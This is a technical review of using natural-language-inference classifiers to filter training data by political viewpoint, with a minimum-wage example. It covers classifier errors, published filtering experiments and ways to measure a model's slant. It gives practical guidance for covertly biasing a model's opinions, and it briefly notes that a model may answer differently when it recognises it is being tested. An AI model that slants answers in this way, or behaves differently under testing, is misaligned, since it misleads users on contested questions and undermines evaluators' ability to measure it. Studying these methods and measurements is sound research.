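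The judges confirmed 32 of 293 flagged pairs (10.9%) from policies collected in 2026 and 79 of 663 (11.9%) from policies collected in 2015, so about eight in nine were false alarms. Brackin has not checked the judges against human experts, and privacy policies are very different from opinion pieces. Real contradictions were probably rare among the pairs tested, which lowers any classifier's precision.

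Brackin's counts also give a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, which doesn't depend on the base rate the way precision does. The NLI model flagged 18% of the pairs it scored in each collection. If about 11% of all those flags were right, it wrongly flagged around 16% of the pairs that were not contradictions. The earlier example assumed a rate of 5% at the low threshold. In that invented corpus, a keyword search picked out 73,000 passages that did not oppose a higher minimum wage. At a rate of 16%, the filter would delete about 11,700 of them, and its precision would fall from 86% to 65%.

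### Whether NLI training helps with stance

The low scores could mean that ready-made models only need a few examples of the new task. Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, publishing their hypotheses and plans before running the experiments. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with and without earlier NLI training, on 100 examples from each of seven stance datasets in turn. NLI training raised the average F1 score only from 0.469 to 0.502.

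The benefit of NLI training depended on the task. For deciding whether two texts took the same side, it raised the F1 score on datasets with two labels from 0.539 to 0.623 when the model read both texts together. For deciding whether a text was for or against a topic, which is closer to what a contradiction filter does, the score rose only from 0.534 to 0.541.

The type of text mattered more. On the same-side task, models with NLI training scored 0.77 and 0.73 on two datasets of arguments about formal proposals, such as whether the European Union should adopt a single working language. They scored 0.56 on a dataset taken from varied web documents, with one-word topics such as "abortion". A contradiction filter falls between these cases because its target statement is a full sentence, like a formal proposal, but its passages come from the open web.

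Conversation is even harder to classify. Zaman and Garimella (2025), in *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows*, wanted to label 2.13 million exchanges between hosts and guests as agreement, disagreement or neutral. They first fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder (a fairly small model suited to labelling text rather than writing it), on 160 exchanges from Tucker Carlson's show. Its accuracy was barely 55%, and adding an existing collection of labelled arguments to the training data reduced this to 48.5%. A fine-tuned DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters eventually reached 89%.

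The larger model also had more and better training data, so its size can't be credited with the whole improvement. The same DeepSeek model scored 69% when trained on an earlier set that the researchers had not fully checked by hand. One problem with that set was that paid online workers had often marked a guest's "mm-hm" or "yeah" as agreement. The test sets also changed between these stages. Zaman and Garimella don't describe either model as an NLI model, so their results are better evidence of how hard it is to detect disagreement in live speech than of how well a ready-made NLI filter would work.

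### Models trained on political text

The Political DEBATE models did much better. Burnham and colleagues started with two general NLI models based on DeBERTa and trained them further on a collection of political documents, including tweets, news articles and congressional newsletters. The full collection has 201,691 documents, and about a third of them concern stance. The researchers tested the models on about 15,000 documents paired with hypotheses that did not appear in the training data, even in reworded form.

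Across stance, topic, events and hate speech combined, the DEBATE models did better than the general NLI models and also better than Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best large models available. On stance alone, DEBATE and Claude were both well ahead of the others. The larger DEBATE model has 304 million parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. The Llama and Claude models date from 2024, and current large models are far more capable, so DEBATE's lead may not have lasted.

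The test was also fairly easy for DEBATE. The test documents came from the same sources as the training data, and the researchers had removed every document on which GPT-4 or GPT-4o disagreed with the original human label. This probably removed many mistaken labels, but it would also have removed documents that are hard to interpret, which a web filter has to handle.

Burnham and colleagues say that the models work best without extra training under three conditions:

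- A reader can work out the label from the text alone, without knowing who wrote it or when.
- The label is a commonly understood idea, such as support for a policy, rather than a category invented for one project.
- The document is short, usually a sentence or paragraph, or can be split into short pieces.

A target statement about the minimum wage easily meets the second condition. Web passages often don't meet the first, because a sentence such as "We can't afford another one of these" makes sense only in context. The models are also trained only on English.

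When an idea is harder to define, a few labelled examples can close much of the gap between the DEBATE models and Llama. In one test, the models read survey answers about what democracy meant to people and had to find those about "liberty and rights", excluding any that were only about voting rights. Llama did better at first because it could read detailed instructions. After 10 labelled answers the DEBATE models were about level with it, and after 25 the larger DEBATE model was ahead.

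### Negation

MultiNLI contains a shortcut that can mislead a filter. Words such as "not", "no" and "never" are much more common in hypotheses that contradict the premise, so a model can learn to associate them with contradiction without comparing the two texts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a very simple classifier on the words of the hypothesis alone. It labelled 54.3% of MultiNLI pairs correctly, while guessing among the three labels would get about 33%. The same method got only 42% to 43% on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset whose writers tried to fool NLI models.

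They also deleted every noun from the test pairs. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, even though many of the remaining sentences would make little sense to a person. A larger RoBERTa model kept only 24% on ANLI. Some of a model's accuracy on MultiNLI therefore seems to come from how people wrote the hypotheses, and that part won't carry over to web passages.

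The shortcut matters for a filter when the target statement, used as the hypothesis, contains a negation. Suppose a developer wants a model that opposes a higher minimum wage and writes "The minimum wage should not be raised". The word "not" could raise the contradiction score of every passage, including the historical sentence about 1938. A threshold chosen separately for this statement would offset some of the increase, since the statement is the same for every passage. Wording it without a negation, as "The minimum wage should stay where it is", would be safer still. The shortcut could also weaken the rule that compares a statement with its negation, because the negated version might get too low an entailment score.

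Negation in the passage might also cause false contradictions. "Raising the minimum wage does not destroy jobs" supports the original target statement, but it contains "not" next to the words of that statement. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis didn't test whether negation in the premise has this effect.

Large language models seem less dependent on the shortcut. On 148 new pairs written to avoid such cues, the eight models tested were right 93% to 98% of the time. This supports having a large model check passages that an NLI model has flagged, especially when the target statement contains a negation.

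### Quoted opinions, concessions and sarcasm

A newspaper might write, "The restaurant association said the minimum wage is high enough already." The reporter hasn't taken a side, so the passage doesn't oppose the target statement. But the association's claim does, and a model that ignores who is speaking will probably report a contradiction.

Burnham and colleagues tested a similar problem with quote tweets, in which one person comments on another's post. The model had to identify the commenter's stance towards a member of Congress without confusing it with the stance in the original post. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the large general NLI model scored below zero and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.29. The larger DEBATE model scored 0.88 and the smaller one 0.62. The researchers had trained the DEBATE models on this kind of tweet, so the result shows that training can largely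 fix the problem, but not that the same models would handle a newspaper article quoting several people.

Concessions are another likely source of error. "Some small shops will struggle, but Congress should raise the minimum wage anyway" supports raising the minimum wage. If a filter scores the first half separately, or gives it too much weight, it may drop the passage. Zaman and Garimella describe a guest who began "No, I agree. But one of the problems he has" and went on to criticise the person under discussion. Their final model labelled the exchange neutral, as they say it often does with mixed answers. A filter that removed only contradictions would keep passages labelled this way. Zaman and Garimella give no error rate for concessions, and a ready-made NLI model may be less likely to label them neutral.

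Sarcasm can cause errors in either direction. "Oh sure, $7.25 an hour is plenty to raise a family on" supports raising the minimum wage, but taken literally it opposes a rise, so the filter may delete it. "Great idea, let's raise the minimum wage until every shop in town closes" opposes a rise but literally supports one, so the filter may keep it. Burnham and colleagues unintentionally give another example when they explain how NLI works, quoting a tweet by Donald Trump, "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!", and treating it as entailing that Trump supports global warming. This is correct if the tweet is taken literally, but the tweet reads much more like a joke about people who worry about the climate.

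### Long and off-topic passages

Long passages can produce false contradictions as well as hide real ones. In a trial, Brackin compared whole sections of privacy policies, with a median length of 97 words and a maximum of 5,545. The NLI model flagged descriptions of a company's security measures as contradicting its promise to keep data secure. It also flagged promises that only reworded earlier ones. Once the system split the text into short statements and compared only promises with practices, these errors disappeared from the examples Brackin examined. Brackin didn't count how often the errors had occurred, and comparing only promises with practices may have helped as much as splitting the text.

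Off-topic text can lead to false contradictions because the two captions in an SNLI pair always describe the same photo. A model trained on such pairs may decide that "The state should keep its sales tax at 6%" contradicts "The minimum wage should be raised", because one sentence is about keeping a number the same and the other is about raising a number.

Even careful checking may not remove all such errors. Brackin told the judges to reject pairs about different products or groups of users. They still confirmed some pairs in which the promise covered one product, such as Duolingo's reading app for children, and the practice concerned the company's services in general. Those decisions are defensible, since a general statement may include the product, but the text didn't make clear whether it did.

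Selecting passages by subject beforehand removes some of these errors. In early experiments, Brackin included pairs that mostly described procedures, on subjects such as security and data retention. The judges looked at 47 of these pairs and confirmed no contradictions.

### Two kinds of neutral

The neutral label covers two different situations. In *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) call a pair a true neutral when a reader finds no strong reason to choose entailment or contradiction, and a conflicting neutral when the reader finds strong reasons for both. One of their SNLI examples concerns which way two people face when they embrace. Annotators disagreed about the label because the two would normally face in opposite directions, but one could be hugging the other from behind.

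SNLI and MultiNLI leave a pair out of training when no label gets a majority. Models do seem able to distinguish neutral pairs with high annotator agreement from those with low agreement. Nighojkar and colleagues trained five encoders to separate these two kinds, and the encoders did better than when they had to put all low-agreement pairs into a single category called "disagreement".

The sentence about 1938 is a true neutral towards "The minimum wage should be raised". An article that gives equal space to economists on both sides is better described as a conflicting neutral, although this extends the term from ambiguous captions to balanced arguments. A filter should keep both texts, but their scores may differ widely. If the model gives the article raw numbers of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 3 for contradiction, the article's contradiction score is 0.47, compared with 0.02 for the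 sentence about 1938 in the earlier example. The filter would narrowly keep the article at a threshold of 0.5 but delete it at 0.4.

Splitting an article into sentences makes this worse if the filter uses the highest sentence score, because the filter can then remove the whole article over one quoted opponent. The developer could instead subtract the highest entailment score from the highest contradiction score, much as HallDetect compares the two. The filter would keep a balanced article, which would score close to zero. But it would also miss more real opposition, because an article that opposes a rise and briefly quotes a supporter would score close to zero too.

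### Opposition that is not a contradiction

NLI models also miss opposition because much of it doesn't contradict anything. Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025), in *Misleading through Inconsistency*, built a benchmark of 698 pairs of political statements, mostly from websites that help German and Swiss voters compare parties. At least five people labelled each pair. They marked 96 pairs as consistent and 118 as unrelated, and divided the other 484 into three types:

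| Type of inconsistency | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: the wording alone rules out both being true | "We support the yellow party" and "We never want to collaborate with the yellow party" | 183 |
| Factual: knowledge of the world makes the two hard to combine | "We will provide extensive social benefits" and "We will lower all taxes" | 122 |
| Indirect: both can be true, but they pull against each other on some value | Voting for stricter data privacy rules and working on very precise targeted advertising | 179 |

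Only 38% of the inconsistent pairs were surface contradictions, so an NLI model that detected all of these and no others would miss 301 of the 484. An actual NLI model might also catch some of the factual inconsistencies, but the benchmark tested people and large language models rather than NLI classifiers, so it doesn't measure how many. Because the researchers tried to include enough pairs of every type, the proportions don't show how common each type is in ordinary political writing. They do give some idea of how much a filter could miss beyond the 29% of attacks in Cabrio and Villata's debate data that were not contradictions.

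People also find it hard to agree on indirect opposition. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, individual annotators' agreement with the majority was 0.42 for surface contradictions and 0.25 for indirect inconsistency. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the better models in the test, scored 0.39 and 0.28. Using a large language model instead of an NLI model therefore might not help much with indirect inconsistency, although the models tested were older.

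This disagreement also affects the hand-labelled sample used for calibration. Some readers will say the passage "Family shops are the heart of this town, and wages are already their biggest cost" opposes a higher minimum wage, while others will say it takes no position. If the developer labels it as opposition, the filter's measured recall will be lower than if the developer labels it as neutral, even though the filter's output is the same.

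### Which passages a filter would wrongly delete

These errors suggest that a contradiction filter would wrongly delete some kinds of harmless text more often than others. The passages most at risk are probably those that mention opposition without sharing it, such as news reports that quote opponents, articles that weigh both sides and essays that answer objections. Passages with many negations may be at risk too. This is an inference from separate tests, which measured accuracy on whole datasets or on one kind of text and didn't compare how often a filter would delete each kind.

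An average error rate could hide this pattern. Suppose that 15,000 of the 73,000 non-opposing passages on the minimum wage report or discuss both sides. If the filter wrongly deletes 40% of these balanced passages (6,000) and 3% of the others (1,740), its overall false-positive rate is only about 11%.

Some of these mistakes would push the corpus in the direction the developer wants, since deleting a news report that quotes opponents also removes their arguments. Others would work against the developer. A good essay in favour of a higher minimum wage usually describes the case against it before answering it, and the filter may delete the whole essay because of that description. A short post that only says "Raise the wage!" contains nothing to trigger a false contradiction. The remaining support could therefore be cruder than in the original corpus, while most indirect opposition would stay.

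A developer can check for this while calibrating the threshold. The people who label passages for stance can also note whether each one quotes someone, discusses both sides, answers an objection or contains a negation. The developer can then calculate the false-positive rate for each group. About 200 non-opposing passages per group would be enough to measure a rate of 40% to within seven percentage points. If one group's rate is much higher than the rest, the developer can have a large language model or a person review its flagged passages before deleting them. The developer can also fine-tune the NLI model on examples of that kind, as Burnham and colleagues did with quote tweets.

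## Experiments that filtered training data with an NLI model

No published study seems to have used an NLI model to filter a training corpus by viewpoint, trained a language model on the remaining text and measured the opinions it expressed. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) used a large model to label the stance of training documents on eight policy issues and looked for a correlation with models' behaviour, but didn't test the effect of removing documents. Faulborn and colleagues used an NLI model on language models' answers, not on training data.

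A direct test would compare models trained on at least three versions of a corpus: the full text, the filtered text, and a random sample as large as the filtered text. The random sample would show how much of any change comes from training on less text.

The closest experiments to this topic targeted factual errors rather than slant. Researchers used NLI models to remove claims from training data that a source document didn't support, then trained text-writing models on the result and checked what they wrote. A filter for slant would instead compare each example with a target statement and remove opposing opinions. The factual-error experiments can still show whether an imperfect NLI filter changes a trained model's output at all.

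### Removing unsupported claims

News headlines often include facts that aren't in the article's opening, and a model trained on such headlines may start to invent facts. One model's headline placed an attack in Kashmir, although the sentence it was summarising gave no location and the attack had happened in southern Egypt.

Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, asked three people to check 1,000 English headlines against the first sentence of each article. The sentence entailed the headline in 70.3% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned a RoBERTa model, already trained on MultiNLI, on 761 of these labelled pairs, and it reached 91.7% accuracy on other labelled pairs. They used it to drop every training pair it did not label as entailment, 29% of 3.8 million pairs. For Japanese news they used a less accurate classifier (83.9%) and dropped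 51% of 1.7 million pairs.

The share of new headlines that the classifier judged to be entailed rose from 85.8% to 91.5% in English and from 90.3% to 95.7% in Japanese. The same classifier had filtered the training data, so these figures may partly reflect its own mistakes. A simpler measure that doesn't depend on the classifier, the share of a headline's words that also appear in the source, rose only from 75.4% to 77.6% in English.

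One person also judged 109 headlines from each model. The number of truthful headlines rose from 84 before filtering to 93 after in English, and from 98 to 101 in Japanese. But the second model in this check was also trained on machine-written headlines for the articles Matsumaru and colleagues had dropped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, first tested whether unsupported training text causes unsupported output. They took a clean collection of chart summaries and inserted a sentence of unrelated machine-written text into each one. A model trained on the clean version added no outside information in 50 summaries. One trained on the altered version did so in 27 of 50.

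They then cleaned two real collections with Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, without fine-tuning it. The model compared each sentence of a summary with the chart's data, written out as text, and the researchers deleted sentences with an entailment score of 0.3 or less. Of 100 cleaned summaries they checked, 31 still contained unsupported information.

The table shows how the output's scores changed on NUBIA, an automatic measure that itself uses NLI. The smaller collection has 8,147 charts and the larger one has 34,811.

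| Training data | Agreement | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, unfiltered | 33.2% | 44.4% | 22.3% |
| Smaller collection, filtered | 33.1% | 56.5% | 10.2% |
| Larger collection, unfiltered | 39.3% | 39.3% | 21.3% |
| Larger collection, filtered | 40.3% | 44.5% | 15.1% |

Contradictions fell by more than half for the smaller collection and by 29% for the larger one. Agreement hardly changed, because neutral content replaced most of the contradictions. If a viewpoint filter worked the same way, the trained model would oppose the target statement less often but support it no more often.

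Human readers confirmed the improvement for the smaller collection, finding outside information in 38% of summaries before filtering and 17% after. The model trained on filtered data also wrote shorter summaries, 28% of which were a single sentence, because the filter had deleted sentences from the training examples without replacing them.

### Ruling out other explanations

A model trained on filtered data can score better because the same classifier filtered the data and graded the output. *WikiSplit++*, which introduced a cleaned dataset for splitting complex sentences into simple ones, tested for this. A large DeBERTa model removed 36.6% of about 994,000 examples and also judged whether the original sentences entailed the trained model's output. On one test set of Wikipedia sentences, filtering raised the share of entailed output from 95.5% to 98.0%. Filtering with either of two other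 classifiers, while still grading with DeBERTa, gave 98.3%. The gain therefore didn't come from using the same classifier twice, although all three classifiers had learned from NLI datasets and could share some mistakes.

The score rose less on a second set of Wikipedia sentences, from 99.0% to 99.1%, and fell on sentences from contracts, from 96.9% to 96.4%. These results also include the effect of reversing the order of the simple sentences in the training examples.

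Filtering alone raised the score on the first set to 97.7%, but it also raised the share of sentences the model copied unchanged from its input, from 2.5% to 7.4%. A copied sentence always follows from the original, so part of the gain may have come from the model doing less of its task. Similarly, a model trained on text filtered for a viewpoint might express less opposition to that viewpoint because its output contains less about the subject. A test of its opinions would need to distinguish this from real agreement.

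The researchers also checked for bias in what the classifier removes by running it on correct, human-written examples, all of which it should have accepted. It accepted every example from the two Wikipedia sets and 98.8% of those from contracts, although the paper's main results give a lower figure for contracts, 92.6%. The classifier is therefore somewhat more likely to remove text in a style it handles less well. In a corpus about the minimum wage, it could remove more legal or technical writing than newspaper prose.

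The smaller size of the filtered data is another possible explanation. Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, controlled for size using about a million BBC articles with summaries in 45 languages. Their filter kept summaries with an NLI entailment score above 0.5, an average of 41% per language, ranging from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese. They trained one model on the filtered examples and another on the same number of randomly chosen examples in each language. They found using the NLI scores made the summaries more faithful than those of the comparison models, in both automatic and human evaluations.

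Aharoni and colleagues also tried keeping every example and adding a tag to each article to show whether its summary had passed the filter. When they used the trained model, they always gave it the tag for "passed". A developer who wanted to promote a viewpoint could do the same, and would then keep the neutral passages that a filter wrongly flags. But the model would still learn the opposing arguments, and might produce them if given a different tag.

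### Comparing text with chosen statements

A viewpoint filter has no source document for each passage, only a few statements that the developer has chosen. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *TrustDataFilter*, built a system with a similar design to clean collections of facts:

1. The system stores a set of statements that people have marked as correct.
2. For each new statement, it finds the most similar trusted one.
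3. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI labels the pair.
4. Another language model, such as GPT-3.5, judges separately whether the new statement is reliable.
5. A decision tree, a set of branching rules learned from labelled examples, combines the two results and accepts or rejects the statement.

The researchers added accepted statements to the trusted set and ran the whole process five times. The process would be close to a contradiction filter if the trusted statements were opinions instead of facts and step 4 were left out.

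Across three collections of true and false statements, on biology, school science and radiation, the system was about three percentage points more accurate on average than the language model alone. On the radiation statements, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 85.0% to 90.9%. To check that the trusted statements mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant sentences, and accuracy fell to 86.1%. Another model, Qwen2, scored 83.8% alone, 88.9% with the full system and 88.3% with the irrelevant sentences. Most of Qwen2's gain must have come from something other than the comparison with trusted facts, perhaps the decision tree.

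Zhang and colleagues didn't train a text-generating model on the accepted statements, so the share of data that the system removes matters less here than in the other experiments. They tested only whether the classifier can recognise unwanted text. Many of the false statements were deliberate distortions of true ones, which probably contradict the trusted facts more directly than most opposing web passages contradict a target statement.

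Cao, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *A Model-Agnostic Data Manipulation Method for Persona-based Dialogue Generation*, trained models on text that an NLI model had selected by comparing it with short statements. The text came from conversations in which people played characters described in four to six sentences, such as "I have a dog". They kept a reply if the NLI model judged that it entailed one of its character's sentences, and shortened the example to that sentence, the previous remark and the reply. This reduced the 65,719 examples to 26,693.

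A small model was trained from scratch on several versions of the data. In the table, consistency is an NLI model's score for how well the replies fit the character. Perplexity measures how badly the trained model predicts real replies, so lower is better.

| Training data | Consistency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.235 | 38.3 |
| Selected examples at full length, then all examples | 0.352 | 38.3 |
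| Selected and shortened examples, then all examples | 0.454 | 37.9 |
| Selected and shortened examples only | 0.637 | 104.8 |

The model trained only on selected examples was the most consistent with its characters but much worse at predicting real replies. The researchers attribute this to the shortened format, which differs from that of real conversations, so the table doesn't show how much of the harm came from the selection itself. Training on the selected examples first and then on everything improved consistency less, but without worsening perplexity. That order could suit a developer who wants to give a model a slant without damaging its general ability, but the later training would also reintroduce the opposing text.

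The gain was much smaller for GPT-2, which was already pretrained on a large amount of text, than for the model trained from scratch. The full method also adds machine-written examples. With it, the share of replies that human judges rated consistent with the character rose from 50.8% to 54.8% for GPT-2 and from 30.4% to 51.3% for the other model. Anyone filtering text for fine-tuning or continued pretraining would start with a model more like GPT-2, though far larger.

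### A filter that did better than entailment

An NLI filter can also do worse than another method even when it removes errors more accurately. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) had three language models write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They split the texts into individual claims, removed some, and fine-tuned each model on the rest.

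The researchers compared two main ways of choosing claims. The entailment filter kept a claim if a classifier called MiniCheck gave it more than a 50% probability of being supported by the matching Wikipedia article. The other filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity as it processes the claim. A third version kept claims at random. All three versions kept the same number of claims, so that differences in length wouldn't affect the comparison.

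The table shows the percentage of claims in new biographies that the Wikipedia articles supported.

| Claims kept for fine-tuning | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Accepted by the entailment filter | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

The probe gave the best result for every model on all three kinds of text, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points, even though the claims it kept were less accurate than those kept by the entailment filter. MiniCheck also graded the results, so any bias in the grading should have favoured the entailment filter. Newman and colleagues suggest that training on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to guess, while the probe tends to keep less detailed claims that the model already treats as true.

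The probe doesn't fully replace entailment, because it was trained on MiniCheck's labels for a separate set of subjects. But the result means that a filter's precision and recall can't predict which filtered corpus will produce the better model, so a developer comparing two viewpoint filters would need to train a model on the output of each.

For Mistral, the entailment filter improved on no fine-tuning by 40 percentage points, but fine-tuning on randomly chosen claims accounted for 24 of them. Without that control, the filter would have looked more than twice as effective as it was. Even with random claims, fine-tuning made the answers much shorter and refusals more common.

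### Correcting the output instead of the data

NLI models can also keep a chatbot consistent with a chosen character while it talks. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (*Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, 2018) built a dataset of 310,110 training pairs from the same kind of role-played conversations. They counted two remarks as a contradiction if the same person would be unlikely to make both, so "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor", although somebody could be both. An NLI model trained on these pairs reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with about 46% for one trained on SNLI photo captions.

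Their chatbot chooses its reply from a list of candidates, and the NLI model lowers the score of any candidate that contradicts the character. If s is a candidate's original score and c its highest contradiction score against any of the character's sentences (or 0 if it contradicts none), then

new score = s − λ(s₁ − sₖ)c

where s₁ is the best original score, sₖ is the score of the candidate in place k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used λ = 1 and k = 10, so a top candidate with a contradiction score of 1 drops to the level of the tenth.

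On questions about the character's likes and dislikes, the chatbot's first choice contradicted the character in 17.6% of cases before this change and 4.1% after it. On questions about possessions, pets and family, the figure fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. These tests deliberately included many contradicting candidate replies. In live conversations, human judges rated 25% of the chatbot's remarks as contradictions before the change and 16% after it, adjusted for differences between judges.

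*Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used NLI scores during training instead. The researchers rewarded each of the model's replies according to its highest entailment score minus its highest contradiction score against the sentences describing the character. A second reward encouraged natural-sounding replies. A separate NLI model found contradictions in 5.6% of the replies, compared with 12.1% for the same model without the rewards and 9.0% for the best competing model.

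When the researchers left out the reward for natural language, contradictions still fell to 7.2%, but the replies became less fluent and more repetitive. Human judges didn't confirm the gain in consistency, rating most replies as neutral towards the character.

Both methods act directly on the model's output, while a filter only changes its training data. Welleck and colleagues left the chatbot unchanged, so removing the NLI model would bring the contradictions back. Song and colleagues changed the model by using rewards based on its own replies, so training could discourage a contradiction wherever the model had learned it. A filter can't discourage what the model has already learned, so if the model picks up opposition to a higher minimum wage from a passage the filter missed, nothing later in the process corrects it.

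### How far the results apply to opinions

In the headline and chart experiments, readers can check whether an example is correct by comparing it with a source, such as the article under a headline, and the researchers can measure success in the same way. There is no such source for whether the minimum wage should rise, so a passage opposing an increase is unwanted only because the developer has chosen to favor one.

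This difference may matter little to the classifier, which compares two texts whether the second is a fact or an opinion. The dialogue experiments support this. No source settles whether a character should like country music, but the researchers wrote down a preference and could use an NLI model to enforce it. However, that model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled sentence pairs of the same kind, and the statements it compared were much simpler than most political positions.

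The difference matters more for what the trained model learns. A model that writes headlines can learn to stay within the article, and do so with every new article. In the dialogue experiments, the model sees the character's description before each reply, so it learns to follow whatever description it gets. After viewpoint filtering, the model isn't shown the target statement. Any lean towards it would have to come from having read fewer arguments against it. None of these experiments tested whether leaving out one side's arguments has that effect.

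The filters for headlines, charts, sentence splitting and summaries kept only entailed text. This stricter rule changes a corpus much more than removing only contradicted text would.

Unwanted text was also far more common in these experiments than it would be in most web corpora, which makes high precision easier to reach. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 91.7% of wanted text and 91.7% of unwanted text. If about 30% of the text is unwanted, as in the English headlines, 83% of what the classifier removes is unwanted. At the 3% assumed for the invented corpus, that share falls to 25%.

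## How a model's slant is measured

A viewpoint filter works only if the trained model's answers lean towards the target statement. There are four main ways to test this. For the minimum wage, they might look like this:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The model rates "The minimum wage should be raised" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". |
| Free answer | A user writes "My town is voting on a higher minimum wage. What should I know?" and a judge scores the reply for stance. |
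| Paired prompts | The model writes one speech for a rise and one against it, and a judge compares them. |
| Probability | Researchers calculate how probable the model finds speeches by supporters and by opponents of a rise. |

### Questionnaires

Many studies use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. It gives one score for economic views and one for social views, each from −10 to 10.

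Faulborn and colleagues used a simpler score. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed. They then subtracted the left-wing result from the right-wing one and halved the difference. Results of 0.4 for left-wing statements and −0.2 for right-wing ones give a score of −0.3, a lean to the left. They also tested a reversed version of every statement, so a model that agrees with everything scores zero.

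A score near zero can mean that the model is moderate or that its answers have little to do with the questions. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight models in 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. Random guessing averages out to the centre in this design, so they warn against reading the smallest models' near-central scores as centrism. In a filter study, if training damaged a model so badly that it answered at random, the model would seem to have lost its earlier opposition to a higher minimum wage.

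Questionnaires are especially unreliable for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to answer requests. Continued pretraining on filtered text would often produce such a model. Faulborn and colleagues found that one base version of Llama 2 leaned moderately left when instructed to "Give your opinion on the provided statement" but strongly right when the instruction was "Please respond to the provided statement". *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites Labat and colleagues, who concluded that surveys could not measure the bias of base models because the answers varied too much with the phrasing.

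Even a steady questionnaire score may not predict how a model judges a concrete proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss election questionnaire and then asked some of them to vote on 48 real referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but with centrist parties on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes (correlation −0.25), but only eight models took both tests, too few to rule out a moderate link.

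One of them, Grok 4.20, voted No on 45 of the 48 referendums. It rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. A researcher who had asked it only about raising the minimum wage could have mistaken its general tendency to vote No for opposition to that policy.

### How much the wording matters

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how much political wording changes a model's answers. They tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some questions came in pairs that differed only in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers within a pair differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the wording suggested. The seven models with published parameters gave answers on opposite sides of the issue for 16.9% of these pairs,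 compared with 4.2% for the three closed models.

Loaded premises had a larger effect, 1.14 points. One question might mention pressure on public services before asking about immigration, while its counterpart might mention economic growth. Some of the 1.14 points may reflect agreement with the premise, because the multiple-choice versions were separate statements rather than rewordings of one question.

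If researchers ask the filtered and unfiltered models differently worded questions, they could easily miss a 0.3-point change in the answers, or find a change that isn't there. Asking both models the same question helps, but one question isn't enough. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), the political framing of the prompt explained 88% of the variation in economic scores, while average differences between models explained 2.5%. The 88% is partly a result of the design, because the researchers chose framings that covered the whole political range. But the models also reacted differently to the same framing, and this explained three to seven times as much variation as the average differences between them. A filtered model might therefore look more favourable to a policy than the unfiltered one under one wording and less favourable under another.

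Other studies found more stable results. Barmettler cites Sakhawat and colleagues, who found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation and phrasing under 2%. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models sometimes changed their votes when researchers reworded the prompt, but the broad ideological patterns stayed the same. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because neutral rewording changes a question much less than political framing does.

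In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) handled unstable answers by asking about each politician's post in seven ways, five of them multiple-choice, and discarding cases where the results conflicted. This gives a clearer picture of the positions a model holds consistently, but it would suit a filter study less well, because a small effect might show up first in the cases where the model's answers are inconsistent.

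### Free answers and the judges who score them

Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice questionnaires, and the two can give different results. For the seven open models in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, multiple-choice and free-text scores fell on the same side of the scale in only 70.6% of cases.

The way prompts are written can affect the measured slant. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared prompts made by inserting a phrase into a template, such as "Write an essay about X", with prompts that a language model wrote to imitate real ones. Human raters found the templated prompts less realistic, and language models distinguished the two kinds even more sharply. When prompts were meant to be neutral, the templated ones exaggerated the tested model's lean in the direction of the inserted phrase. Chalkidis also warned that a model may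 answer differently if it recognises that it is being tested, but did not check whether this happened.

Another language model usually scores the answers, and it can be slanted itself. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judge models on answers written as controls. A clearly left-leaning answer scored 50.1 on average and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, but a balanced answer scored 15.5 instead of zero. An error like this matters less when researchers compare two models than when they call one model neutral.

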